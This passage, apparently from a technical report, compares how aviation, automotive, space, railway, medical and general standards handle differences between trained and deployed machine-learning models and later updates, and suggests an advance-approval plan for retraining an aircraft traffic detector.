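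| Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | Separate components, then the integrated system | Evaluate differences between development and target environments | Retrain, revalidate, reapprove and redeploy |
| Space: ECSS handbook | Guidance, 2024 | Trained model, then optimised model, also on the target | Repeat the tests and check that any loss is acceptable | Introduce the new version gradually and monitor it |
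| Railways and general industry: ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report, 2024 | No separate rule for each version | Analyse the risk of lost performance | Regression validation |
| Medical devices: FDA rules and guidance | Binding quality rules, non-binding AI guidance | Representative product | Validate the device as released | Follow an authorised plan, or check whether the change needs a new submission |
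| Any industry: AMLAS | Voluntary method, 2021 | Trained model, then the integrated system | Test the model within the system | Repeat the affected stages |

Aviation has the strictest requirements for the relationship between the trained and deployed models. EASA asks for numerical generalisation bounds, an exact description of the trained model and a tolerance for differences between the two models' outputs. The conversion provisions in the other fields include no such tolerance, so a developer could satisfy them by showing that the two models have similar average scores. A car maker could use Valot and colleagues' budget method to set a tolerance without waiting for a new standard.

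The other fields are ahead of aviation on what happens after approval. ECSS gives practical advice on radiation damage, keeping the original model for investigations, and running old and new versions side by side. The FDA can approve a series of future versions in advance, but none of EASA's objectives for the two models provides for this. A plan for advance approval in aviation would suit the traffic detector, whose developers will want to retrain it as they collect images from new routes and seasons. The plan would have to cover training, conversion and tests on the target, because every update would put a new inference model on the aircraft.
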